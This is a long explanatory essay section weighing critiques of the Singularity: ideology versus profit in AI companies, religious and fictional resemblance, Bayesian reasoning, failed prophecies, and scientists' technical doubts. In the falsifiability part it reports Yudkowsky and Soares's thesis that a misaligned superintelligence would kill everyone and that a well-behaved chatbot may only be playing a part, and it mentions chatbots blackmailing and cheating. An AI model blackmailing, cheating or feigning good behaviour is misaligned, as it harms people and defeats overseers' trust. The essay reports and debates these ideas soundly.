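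Horgan recommended *More Everything Forever* (2025) by Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics. Becker examines whether superintelligence, immortality and the settlement of space are possible and whether anyone should want them. He says that Yudkowsky, Vinge, Kurzweil and others all believe technology can solve every problem. In a review he first wrote for *Lawfare* in 2025, Farrell reports Becker's response that people have to accept physical limits before they can see what political choices they really have.

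Jeff Bezos has used almost the same premise to reach the opposite conclusion. In a clip that Becker shows in his talks, Bezos argues that people should move into space because staying on Earth would mean limiting their numbers and energy use. Bezos is right that a finite planet has limits, but those limits don't settle how people should share its energy in the meantime, and Becker's criticism is strongest on this point.

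Farrell compared today's AI leaders with the alchemists who won the support of the Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II and wasted his realm's money on a search for the philosopher's stone. Like the AI leaders, the alchemists promised endless wealth and life. Farrell thought governments were listening to such promises again, and wrote that the Biden administration had bet national security on AGI being close. The comparison shows that rulers can spend heavily on a false idea, but whether they are doing so now depends on the technology. Some AI already works, such as programs that model proteins and the weather, while the alchemists never produced even a little gold. Farrell acknowledged that Becker's book contains little about working AI.

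Nathalie Maréchal, who works on technology policy, changed her mind, as Horgan had. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, an essay published nine days after Coxon's resignation, Maréchal (2026) said that until 2025 she had seen no point in debating "kooks", but that "the kooks are now in power". She called their beliefs the cult of AI and, like others, described the wider worldview as "technofascism". She thinks its goal is to make human labour unnecessary and replace democracy with rule by billionaires.

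Maréchal's best evidence is SpaceX's pitch to investors when it sold shares to the public in June 2026. A large part of the pitch was that the industry would soon create AGI or superintelligence. Beliefs that once circulated on a mailing list now help sell shares in a company worth more than $2 trillion. But a sales pitch is poor evidence of what the seller believes. Maréchal also describes AGI as a sentient, all-knowing and all-powerful being. Many people who expect AGI mean something much more modest, so her description makes their forecast easier to dismiss.

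Maréchal and Coxon issued their warnings in the same month, for nearly opposite reasons. Coxon feared that the companies might succeed, while Maréchal thought the belief that they would succeed was already doing the damage. Both could support tighter control of the companies, but Coxon would want it to limit how capable the systems become, and Maréchal would want it to limit what the systems' owners can do with money and influence.

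### Do the ideas drive the companies?

Critics disagree about whether the ideas motivate the companies. Gebru and Torres think they do, but Horgan writes that effective altruism provides "intellectual cover", which would make it an excuse for people who want money and power anyway. Changing people's minds might slow the race if the ideas are a motive, but companies that use them only as an excuse would find another one.

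Joy had blamed "great financial rewards and global competition" in 2000, ten years before DeepMind was founded. Torres also accepted that Microsoft and Google want profit, and claimed only that the ideas are an equally important part of the explanation. Testing this claim requires finding cases where the ideas and the profit motive would lead to different actions.

The founding of the companies is one such case, and it favours Torres. When DeepMind started, AGI had no obvious customers. Two of its founders spoke at the Singularity Summit that same year, and Jaan Tallinn, who later co-founded two organisations concerned with existential risk, was an early investor. OpenAI announced the same goal in 2015, with a pledge about safety. But Fortune (2024) described how others later joined "the bandwagon". Meta seems to have been driven more by competition than by belief in AGI, since it put AGI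 at the top of its agenda in January 2024, less than three years after renaming itself to reflect a focus on virtual worlds.

So the ideas may have been needed only to start the race. Comparing companies whose leaders have long held these beliefs with companies whose leaders haven't could test this. If both groups spend as much and move as fast, competition is enough to keep the race going. Brennan notes that many people working on AI have never heard of the seven ideologies, which suggests that the work doesn't depend on most employees believing in them. This is weaker evidence about the founders and investors who choose the goal.

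Private records would be better evidence than public speeches, because executives have reasons to sound visionary to investors and responsible to regulators. The most useful records would be messages about a decision in which the company expected to lose money by following its beliefs, since building a profitable product that also fits the vision isn't evidence either way. If its leaders kept pursuing superintelligence when a simpler product would have earned more, that would support Gebru and Torres. So would leaders giving up revenue to slow down because they feared extinction, though Gebru and Torres were warning about a different kind of influence.

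Coxon's account suggests that belief and competition strengthen each other. He said researchers carry on despite the danger because they think a rival will move faster if they stop. Companies in any industry face that pressure, but one that expects to build a superintelligence may think coming second means losing everything, not just some sales, and will take much greater risks to avoid it. Coxon hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up, but he expected the pressure to lead companies to cut corners. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead.

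## Whether resemblance to religion or fiction counts against a forecast

People who call the Singularity a religion, or science fiction, usually mean that it won't happen. They seldom write out the reasoning, but it seems to go like this:

1. The belief in a coming Singularity resembles stories about salvation or the end of the world.
2. Stories of that kind have always been false.
3. So this one is probably false too.

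A forecast's resemblance to religion or fiction can be a reason to doubt it, just as someone who has met ten dishonest salesmen has some reason to doubt the eleventh. But this reasoning works only if the resemblance is close and the earlier stories failed for a reason that also applies to the forecast.

### How close is the resemblance?

The parallels that Geraci and others found mostly concern the ending, in which people get new bodies and the world is purified, while the route to that ending has few precedents. When a philosophy journal published responses to Chalmers's paper on the Singularity, Damien Broderick wrote about its forerunners in science fiction and Eric Steinhart about those in theology. Chalmers found the connections fascinating but pointed out that very few of the works involve an intelligence explosion. The closest to one was in "The Last Evolution", a story by Campbell,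 the editor who had rejected Vinge's. In it, humans under attack from aliens build machines that design smarter machines until the defenders can win.

In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, Eden (2016) complained that critics often attack the plots of films such as *The Terminator* rather than the forecast itself. In nearly all serious accounts, the danger comes from machines that are indifferent to people, not from a robot uprising. Eden also distinguished two forecasts that share a name. In one, AI surpasses people and may destroy them. In the other, people merge with technology and overcome disease and ageing, which is much closer to a story of salvation.

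Eden's distinctions narrow the resemblance but don't remove it, because the world still ends, even if through indifference. The first step of the argument is largely true of what people expect to happen, but much less so of their reasons for expecting it.

### Which past forecasts should count?

The second step depends on what "stories of that kind" includes. A reference class is the set of past cases that forecasters compare something with. A LessWrong user called taw put the Singularity in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", and gave that class a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky replied in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* that Robin Hanson used a different class and so got a different forecast, a problem he called "reference class tennis". Hanson compared the Singularity with the farming and industrial revolutions, which did happen and were followed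 by much faster growth in the world economy.

A third choice is to class AI with other ambitious research projects. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* summarises an estimate based only on how long people had been trying to build AI powerful enough to transform the world, how much they had invested, and the fact that they hadn't yet succeeded. The estimate was an 8% chance of success by 2036 and 20% by 2100. These figures are several years old and weren't based on what AI systems could already do, but they show how far the choice of class can move a forecast away from zero.

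Even taw's class doesn't justify a probability of zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating a probability from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real counts. After 50 failed prophecies and no successes, it gives the next prophecy a 1/52 chance of coming true, or about 2%.

The record may also be unfair because it leaves out wild predictions that came true. Predictions of flight, Moon landings and much longer lives once sounded as implausible as religious prophecies, but people don't now group them with the Second Coming. The class of technical revolutions has the opposite bias, since people remember the steam engine and forget the grand inventions that never worked.

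No reference class fits perfectly. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected several for the risk of catastrophe from superhuman AI, while admitting that such AI is "in a real sense unprecedented". A sensible way to choose is to ask what made the earlier forecasts fail. Hal Lindsey's timetable for the end of the world came from his reading of scripture, which gave him no information about future events. A critic therefore has to look at why people expect a Singularity. Their forecast belongs with Lindsey's if their reasons are equally unconnected with what will happen, but not if they have evidence about computers and research.

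### Where a belief comes from

Logic textbooks warn students against judging a belief by its origin, a mistake called the genetic fallacy. The usual example is the chemist August Kekulé, who dreamt of a snake eating its own tail, concluded that the benzene molecule is a ring, and later confirmed this by experiment. Rejecting the experiments because the idea came from a dream would have been foolish.

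McBrayer (2018), in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, argued that there is no genetic fallacy, because a belief's origins are sometimes relevant. Suppose a driver believes the tank is full because the fuel gauge reads "full". A friend then discovers that the gauge's wire has broken, so the needle moves at random. The driver should stop relying on the gauge, but still has no reason to think the tank is empty. Philosophers say that this discovery undercuts the belief. If the friend had instead found that the factory installed the float the wrong way round, a reading of "full" would be evidence that the tank is empty. That discovery would also rebut the belief, meaning it would give the driver a reason to think it false.

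A debunking argument usually undermines a person's reasons for believing something without settling whether it is true. To show that a forecast is false because hopeful people made it, a critic would need to show that hope reliably leads to false beliefs. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, doubted that wishful thinking does this. He compared it to a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers questions at random and so gets half of all yes-or-no questions right.

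Klement allowed an exception for very detailed predictions, such as an astrologer's account of somebody's life, because a random source will nearly always get them wrong. If hope were the only source of Kurzweil's timetable, most of it would probably be mistaken. The bare claim that machines will one day be more intelligent than people could still be correct.

Debunking also fails if the belief has other support. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) made this point about religion. It matters that human minds are too quick to see invisible agents at work, unless there is incontrovertible direct evidence for God.

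The movement's own view was similar. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Genetic Fallacy*, wrote that an idea's source is irrelevant when there is enough evidence, but that people should consider it when the evidence is less clear. He warned readers to be suspicious of attacks on the origins of beliefs they already dislike, and quoted the stock example "Flight is a religious idea, so the Wright Brothers must be liars". He added that people who reject a source should be extremely suspicious if they still believe what it first suggested to them.

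This test is awkward for Yudkowsky. He has disowned everything he wrote up to 2002, but still believes that a self-improving AI could quickly surpass people and that the first superintelligence would determine everyone's fate. He can answer that the first idea doesn't depend on his early writing, since I. J. Good published it before Yudkowsky was born. That defense is weaker for the second idea, because Yudkowsky made so much of the early case for it.

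John Horgan called the Singularity a religious vision that came from a "yearning for transcendence". In *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?*, John Messerly (2016), a philosopher who writes for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, replied that a belief's origin is separate from its truth, since people can want something to be true and turn out to be right. He also thought Horgan had discredited technological immortality by associating it with the religious kind. In his view, both may come from longing, but only the technological kind has any scientific support.

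Messerly's first reply is correct but limited. His second claims too much, because he supports it only by saying that cracking the brain's code might make uploading possible. Horgan had also suggested, for reasons unrelated to religion, that each mind might be so individual that nobody could extract it from its brain. A defender of uploading has to answer that objection even if the remark about yearning was unfair.

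### A worked example

Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a forecast's resemblance to religion or fiction should count. The figures in this example are invented to illustrate the method.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of a Singularity this century. People hate death and suffering, so they would probably tell hopeful stories about a Singularity whether or not one was on its way. Say the probability that such stories would arise is 0.95 if the forecast is true and 0.9 if it is false. Once the person learns that the stories exist, the new probability is

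(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.095 / 0.905, or about 10.5%.

The stories raise the estimate only slightly. The resemblance would count heavily against the forecast only if hopeful stories were much rarer when the forecast is true than when it is false. If the first figure were 0.45 instead of 0.95, the estimate would fall to about 5%. But people seem to have little reason to tell fewer hopeful stories about something that was really coming.

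The same reasoning does far more damage to an estimate that relies on the believers' conviction. Suppose a reader who hasn't studied the arguments starts with a 10% estimate that the Singularitarians are right. She assumes they would be this sure with probability 0.6 if they were right and only 0.1 if they were wrong, so their confidence multiplies the odds by six and raises her estimate to 40%. Then she learns that hope would have made them almost equally sure in either case. She changes the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.9, and her estimate drops to 10.5%. She has lost nearly everything their confidence had added, but she has no reason to go below 10%.

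A large number of believers adds little evidence for a forecast if they all share the same hope. Treating a hundred of them as independent witnesses, each multiplying the odds by 0.95/0.9, would wrongly raise the odds more than two hundredfold.

Hope may explain belief in Apotheosis, but it can't explain Yudkowsky's current forecast of extinction, which few people want. A critic could suggest that some people enjoy being among the few who see a danger, but would then have to show how often that feeling produces false alarms. Sceptics have motives too, since it is comforting to think that life will go on much as before.

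### What happens when a date passes

We can test whether a belief depends on evidence by watching what people do when the evidence contradicts it. The best-known study is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their paid observers joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago housewife who said she received messages from extraterrestrials. Martin predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand.

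Neither the flood nor the saucers came. According to the book, the group had shown little interest in converts before that night. Martin then received a "Christmas message" saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood, and her followers eagerly began telling the press. The psychologists attributed this change to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that clashes with the facts. In their view, committed believers reduce the discomfort by winning others over.

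In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) compared the book with Festinger's newly opened papers and concluded that its main claims were false and that the psychologists knew it. Martin's followers had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor in the group, had sent announcements to more than fifty editors and publishers. The researchers' own notes describe "a vigorous attempt to sell" the message to some visiting boys before the predicted date.

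Kelly also found that the researchers had shaped the events they described. Martin's group believed that Riecken, whom they called Brother Henry, had a special spiritual status. On the night itself he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken begged for help with his doubts. Laughead answered that he couldn't let himself doubt, and the psychologists treated this speech as confirmation of their theory. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his faith had returned. Martin brightened and wrote the Christmas message.

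The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She taught for decades under another name, but she never defended the prediction in the 24 volumes of her teachings that Kelly examined.

The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief, for *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' belief in UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. Kelly answers that general belief in UFOs doesn't count, because the psychologists had claimed that belief in the particular prophecy survived. Gulyas also thought that the concept of cognitive dissonance could still be valid even if this study had serious flaws, which is reasonable, since other research supports it.

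Scholars also disagree about how other groups fare after a failed prediction. Melton, in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985), argued that religious groups generally survive one. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, replied that survivors are overrepresented because groups that collapse are harder to find and study. Even in the published cases, he found that the group most often ended. He reported that two of Melton's five examples had broken up at once and another had lost many of its members.

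After Kelly's paper on *When Prophecy Fails*, critics of the Singularity can't assume that believers in a failed forecast will cling to it more tightly. The movement had also relied on the book. *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a LessWrong post about the paper, noted that Yudkowsky had used the book as a source for "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs", an essay about how groups grow more extreme after a setback because the moderates leave.

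A missed date should lower a person's confidence that the event will happen, though not necessarily to zero. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a forecaster gives a Singularity a 50% chance of arriving by a certain year, a 30% chance of arriving later and a 20% chance of never arriving. If the year passes without one, the probabilities of the other two outcomes rise to 60% and 40%, so the chance of "never" doubles. A forecaster who moves the date and stays as confident as before is ignoring evidence, as is a critic who treats one missed date as proof that the event will never happen.

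Yudkowsky gave up his doubling sum in 1998, long before the date it implied. He kept the broader idea of an intelligence explosion, much as Martin kept believing in extraterrestrials. Unlike Martin, he had separate arguments for his belief that other people could examine.

### Could anything refute it?

A belief might also deserve the comparison with religion if no possible observation would count against it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made this charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Barnett and his co-authors founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they had a stake in the dispute.

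Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs trained with anything like present methods will end up with strange preferences that their makers didn't intend, and that a superintelligence with such preferences would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues asked what this theory predicts about weaker systems, rather than demanding to see a murderous superintelligence as proof. They thought it predicts nothing definite. Yudkowsky and Soares count a chatbot's bad behavior as evidence of alien drives, but say that a chatbot that behaves well may only be playing a part.

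Barnett and colleagues compared this to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. They added that the bad behaviour listed by Yudkowsky and Soares, such as blackmail, cheating and antisemitism, is familiar in humans and so doesn't suggest an alien mind.

They called the book's method "more theology than science", meaning that Yudkowsky and Soares reason about an idealised, immensely powerful being through parables and long abstract arguments, and offer only two outcomes, success or extinction. They weren't saying that the method sounded religious, or just that it was wrong. Their objection is better than the usual comparison with the Rapture because it addresses how the two men support their conclusion, as a debunking argument should.

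One defender, commenting on the EA Forum, told readers of Barnett and colleagues that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so a logical argument can be a good reason for concern before anyone has observed the dangers. Another thought the dispute over alien drives was beside the point, because a human with superhuman intelligence and selfish aims would also be dangerous.

Other defenders argued that a theory can be tested only against a rival. People who forecast very powerful AI and people who thought it impossible predicted different things, and events could show who was right. But someone who expects powerful AI to be safe and someone who expects it to be deadly may predict the same things until late in its development. In that case, neither forecast is easier to refute.

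If friendly chatbots have a probability of 0.9 under the pessimists' theory and 0.95 under the optimists' theory, then millions of friendly conversations are weak evidence for the optimists' theory, because the conversations all share the same explanation. Barnett and colleagues think the pessimists' theory should have made friendliness much less likely. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, since companies train chatbots to seem friendly. Each side could settle this by writing down in advance what it expects from the next generation of systems, with probabilities. Barnett and colleagues are right that a theory deserves less credit if its proponents state its predictions only afterwards.

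The book's central claim is falsifiable in principle, because people could build a superintelligence with present methods and survive. But if the claim is true, nobody will be left to record the result. Barnett and colleagues answer that AI will pass through many intermediate stages, in which companies can find and correct faults, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. The pessimists reply that success with systems too weak to take over doesn't show that the same methods will work on one that could. The two sides disagree about how smoothly the dangers will grow, and comparing the forecast to theology can't settle that.

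### Chalmers and the premises

Chalmers came to the subject from outside the movement and took the arguments seriously. He began thinking about an intelligence explosion in the early 1990s as a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory, and felt he had invented the idea, though he suspected others had influenced him. He first saw the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997 and spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2009.

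He wanted sceptics to have to say exactly which step they rejected, so he set out the argument in three premises:

1. People will create AI at the human level within centuries.
2. Within decades of that, there will be AI above the human level.
3. Within decades more, there will be AI as far above the most intelligent humans as humans are above mice.

Each premise holds only if nothing intervenes, such as a catastrophe or a decision not to build the next system. This makes the argument much more cautious than Kurzweil's forecasts, which give specific dates, but it also allows that the Singularity may never happen.

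Chalmers thought his plan had partly worked. By his count, about 15 of the 26 responses favoured or were sympathetic to the idea of a singularity, and seven were wholeheartedly sceptical. Only three of the seven sceptics engaged with the argument in detail. One was the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who objected that if each gain in intelligence is much smaller than the last, the total gain will approach a limit. Chalmers answered that he had defined each step as an increase of at least some fixed amount. This deals with the formal objection, but somebody still has to show that steps of that size will keep coming. The two men had identified their point of disagreement, the same question about bottlenecks that Yudkowsky had raised in 1998.

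McDermott also thought people should spend their time on environmental catastrophe and nuclear war instead. Chalmers replied that a topic can be important even if another is more important. He thought that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would still leave millions free to think about the environment.

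Most people can't check every premise themselves, so they need some way to decide which strange ideas are worth their time. If a forecast resembles a failed prophecy, it is fair to ask for better evidence before spending much time on it. Once someone offers that evidence, a critic has to find a fault in the evidence itself.

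## Scientists' doubts about the forecasts, and how the forecasts have fared

Scientists and economists raised most of their technical doubts about the Singularity between 1998 and 2011, when computers could hardly describe a photograph. Later events have weakened some of these doubts and supported others, so it matters which claim each critic doubted. During Robin Hanson's 1998 debate, Nick Bostrom pointed out that Vinge had used one word for three claims: that progress would become almost vertical, that superintelligence would exist, and that nobody could predict what came after. Any one of them could come true without the others. Uploading, the end of ageing and unlimited wealth are further, separate claims.

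### Would smarter machines speed up growth?

Hanson's own objection was economic. A smarter worker or a faster computer makes some kinds of work cheaper, which raises output once. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and grows by 3% a year. If better machines suddenly lift its output to 120, it still grows by 3% the following year, from the higher level. A lasting rise in the growth rate needs a continuing cause, and Hanson found little in the economics of growth to suggest that intelligence or processor speed would be one.

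History also supported his argument. Over the past hundred thousand years growth had accelerated enormously, although human brains, the only processors for nearly all that time, ran no faster. In the twentieth century processors became vastly faster, but growth hardly changed. Computers had in effect made engineers much smarter, but this didn't accelerate Moore's law, because the design work got harder as the engineers got better.

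Hal Finney replied that computers might still be doing too little of the world's thinking to matter. If they do 1% of it and their capacity doubles every two years, the first doubling adds only 1% to the total. After six to seven doublings, or about thirteen years, computers do half of the thinking, and from then on the total gets closer to doubling every two years. Hanson accepted that this might be a plausible way to think about growth, but he wasn't sure that even a two-year doubling was as fast as Vinge meant. A two-year doubling would be growth of about 41% a year, while the world economy grows by roughly 3%.

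Hanson's doubt has held up so far. More than a billion people use AI, but world growth hasn't jumped on anything like that scale. Even in software, where AI has done most, the gains get smaller between writing code and reaching customers. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes a study in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. However, Finney's model also predicts a long quiet period before computers dominate, so slow growth in 2026 doesn't show whether he or Hanson is right. The question would be settled if machines did most of the research and growth still didn't change.

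Max More argued in the same debate that a superintelligence would need money and people's cooperation, so it would mostly have to work at the pace of the organisations around it. More's view fits the past few years better than Vinge's picture of machines that suddenly wake up and transform the world within a month or two. AI companies have had to raise huge sums, build data centres and find customers.

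Hanson also disputed Vinge's claim that people could understand posthumans no better than goldfish understand people. He argued that people, unlike goldfish, can think abstractly, so they should be able to follow a much cleverer mind if someone explains its ideas in enough detail.

An early test came in November 2026, when a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists who proposed the conjecture, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. This supports Hanson, although it is an easy case because the system was only somewhat ahead of the best mathematicians.

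Aaronson had been a sceptic himself. After reading Kurzweil, he wrote in a blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*, that people might build superintelligent AI within a century, but that this was less likely than enthusiasts supposed. He added that the possibility did not excuse neglecting war, poverty and disease. The proof of his conjecture weakens the first objection but does not affect the second.

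### Resistance and levelling off

One contributor to Hanson's discussion objected that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". If technological capability, *x*, starts at 1 and grows at the rate *x*², then *x* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite when time *t* reaches 1. A small resistance changes the growth rate to *x*² − *εx*³, and *x* then levels off at 1/*ε*. That ceiling is 100 if *ε* is 0.01, and a billion if *ε* is a billionth.

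So the objection rules out a literally infinite Singularity, but it doesn't tell anyone how high the ceiling is.

The contributor had in mind glitches, power failures and "outraged humanity", who would get in the way of anyone who took off without them. Vinge had expected resistance to fail, writing in 1993 that even if every government were in deadly fear of the Singularity, laws against it would only ensure that someone else got there first. By late 2026 there was real resistance, but it had not slowed progress much. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but it had not become law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project (December 2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous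 capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Sasha Chislenko, the Extropian who designed recommendation software, worried instead about which trends people choose to extend. Forecasters had first plotted population and then energy use, and growth in both had slowed. They turned next to expansion into space, but moved on to computer memory and speed before that expansion had time to slow. Chislenko suspected that people always look at whatever is about to peak, because that is what excites them. He recalled calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

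Growth in computing power has lasted longer than Chislenko's warning suggested, though its form changed. Single processors stopped getting much faster in the mid-2000s, and engineers began using many of them side by side. Vinge had listed signs that would show his forecast was wrong. He expected that if neurons turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers believed, hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate its design. Clock speeds did level off, but the total computing power available for AI kept growing very fast, so his forecast passed this test.

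Chislenko also warned that a million times more memory and speed would turn a program that could imitate an insect into "a lot of very fast insects". Like Lanier two years later, he was right that hardware needed better methods to go with it. He expected those methods to come slowly, from human designers or artificial evolution. But one general approach, training neural networks on text and images, kept working as the networks grew.

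### The brain scientists of 2008

The engineers' magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the Singularity in June 2008. Its introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, accepted that a machine would one day be conscious, but said that a 25-year timetable "grossly overestimates the speed of technical progress". Most of the doubts in the issue were about brains.

John Horgan's *The consciousness conundrum* (2008) reported that neuroscientists found the forecasts naive. Enthusiasts reasoned that a brain has about a quadrillion synapses, each handling about ten electrical pulses a second, so it performs 10^16 operations a second and a computer could soon match it. In *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, an updated version in Scientific American, Horgan noted that some supercomputers had already passed this figure. But nobody knew the neural code, the rules by which pulses become perceptions,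 memories and intentions.

The simplest candidate for the brain's code is a rate code, in which only the number of pulses matters. The sequences 010101 and 100011 then carry the same message, because each contains three pulses. In a temporal code the timing matters too, so the two sequences carry different messages. Six time slots can hold 64 different patterns but only seven different counts, from zero to six, so anyone who wants to read a brain has to know which code it uses. Neuroscientists also had several other candidates, and Christof Koch, who had spent much of his career on the problem, doubted that there was one universal code.

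The neurobiologist Steven Rose thought that scientists couldn't interpret even a perfect recording of a brain without the whole history of that brain and of the experiences that shaped it. He imagined a "cerebroscope" that registers everything in his brain as he watches a red bus come down the street. A bus had nearly run him over when he was a child, and that memory affects how he responds.

Language models learned to write, program and prove theorems without anyone deciphering the neural code, so the missing code has failed as an argument against machine intelligence. The argument still stands against uploading, because an upload has to preserve a particular person's memories as well as produce intelligent behaviour. But Rose's argument is weaker than it looks, because a copy might preserve his reaction to buses along with everything else, even if no scientist could interpret any part of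 it.

Koch had himself been too optimistic about brain research. In 1998 he bet David Chalmers that within 25 years scientists would find the neural correlates of consciousness, the brain activity that accompanies an experience. Chalmers recalled on the Ohio radio station WYSO (2023) that he had answered "not so fast". Koch conceded the bet in 2023.

The issue also contained a test that machines have since passed. In *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, Koch and Tononi (2008) argued that consciousness depends on how much information a system integrates, a quantity they called Φ. A camera chip with a million light sensors can record 2^1,000,000 patterns, but the sensors work independently, so the chip integrates no information. In their view, a conscious being has a huge range of possible states and can't be split into parts that do the same job separately.

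To test a machine for this, Koch and Tononi proposed showing it a picture and asking it to describe concisely what was happening. No program came close in 2008, and the two researchers called image understanding one of the great unsolved problems of AI. Scientific American's *A Test for Consciousness* presented a later version, in which the machine has to answer "What's wrong with this picture?", a question any six-year-old can answer. AI systems now routinely describe pictures.

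This success doesn't show that the systems are conscious, even on Koch and Tononi's own theory. Φ depends on how a machine's parts affect one another, so two machines could give identical descriptions and have very different amounts of Φ. The test turned out to measure image understanding. Koch and Tononi thought this problem would hold machines back for a long time. Machines overcame it within about fifteen years, but the question of whether they are conscious is no closer to an answer.

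In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann complained about the use of trends and discussed an extrapolation in which links between brains and computers would carry information as fast as speech by 2020. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023), by Francis Willett and colleagues, described a woman with a paralysing disease whose brain implants let her communicate at 62 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute. The forecast was wrong about the date and the speed, but the technology did improve greatly. Vinge, whose response closed the 2008 issue, agreed with Nordmann that anyone who uses trends for outright forecasting "is asking for embarrassment".

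### Brooks and Pinker

The roboticist Rodney Brooks expected machines with human-level intelligence to arrive gradually, and strongly suspected that none would exist before 2030. He gave four abilities that any such machine would need:

- A two-year-old's ability to recognise objects.
- A four-year-old's command of language.
- A six-year-old's manual dexterity.
- An eight-year-old's understanding of other people.

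Brooks thought this might take ten years or a hundred. AI does well at the first ability and has gone far past the second. The fourth is harder to judge, because a program can answer questions about people's feelings correctly and still handle a real person badly. Dexterity remains the clearest gap. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, was also sceptical partly because of fingers, and doubted that machines would match all that evolution had produced, even if they became more capable intellectually.

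Steven Pinker was the most dismissive. He wrote that there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity", and listed the domed cities, jet packs and nuclear-powered cars that had failed to arrive since his childhood. The list is a fair warning about futuristic fantasies in general, but his claim that there was no reason at all was too strong even in 2008, because Good's argument and the growth of computing power were at least weak reasons. Now that AI does part of the work of AI research, the claim is plainly wrong. Pinker made a stronger point when he added, much as Lanier and Chislenko had, that processing power is not a "pixie dust" that solves every problem.

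### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who had also funded a large brain research institute, and his colleague Mark Greaves wrote the best-known technical reply to Kurzweil, *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They accepted that hardware might keep improving, but argued that a superhuman machine would also need software based on a deep scientific understanding of human thought, and that such understanding doesn't grow exponentially. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further, which they called the "complexity brake". They thought people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the Singularity was near.

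Kurzweil answered a week later that the brain can't be as complicated as it looks, because the instructions for growing it have to fit into the genome. He estimated that the genome holds about 50 million bytes once repetitions are removed. This is a good reply to someone who thinks engineers must specify every synapse, but it doesn't show that anyone can work out the finished brain from the genome, since short instructions can produce something very hard to understand.

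Allen and Greaves were largely right about brain science, which still moves slowly, but they wrongly assumed that progress in AI depended on it. They had complained that AI programs were brittle, and that an excellent chess program couldn't use its skill in any other game. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with the same method. Its makers didn't have to understand how people play, because the program could learn and its improvement could be measured by the results of its games.

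Diminishing returns may still slow AI research itself, as each advance uses up some of the easy ideas. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites a well-known economic estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, research effort has to double every 13 years, or grow by about 5.5% a year, to keep progress steady. If AI makes effort grow much faster than that, progress can accelerate even though ideas are getting harder to find.

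### A superintelligence without a break in history

According to Eden, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson was one of a few scientists who accepted superintelligence but rejected the idea of a sudden break. Chaisson measures a system's complexity by the energy that flows through each kilogram of it every second. The Sun produces enormous power, but its mass is so large that this comes to about 0.0002 watts per kilogram. A human body uses roughly 1.4 watts per kilogram, and a brain about 14. Chaisson found that this number has risen faster and faster from galaxies to living things to machines. He thought superintelligence might well be the next step, but saw no reason to consider it more important than the earlier ones.

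This may be correct on the scale of the universe, but it offers people little reassurance. The arrival of humans was also a small step on Chaisson's graph, and it was a disaster for many other large animals. A change can look smooth over billions of years and still happen within one person's lifetime. The evidence since about 2020 favours gradual progress over a leap, as AI systems have improved in many steps, with several companies close behind one another. But this gives Chaisson's theory little support, because the theory would have fitted a jump over a single weekend just as well.

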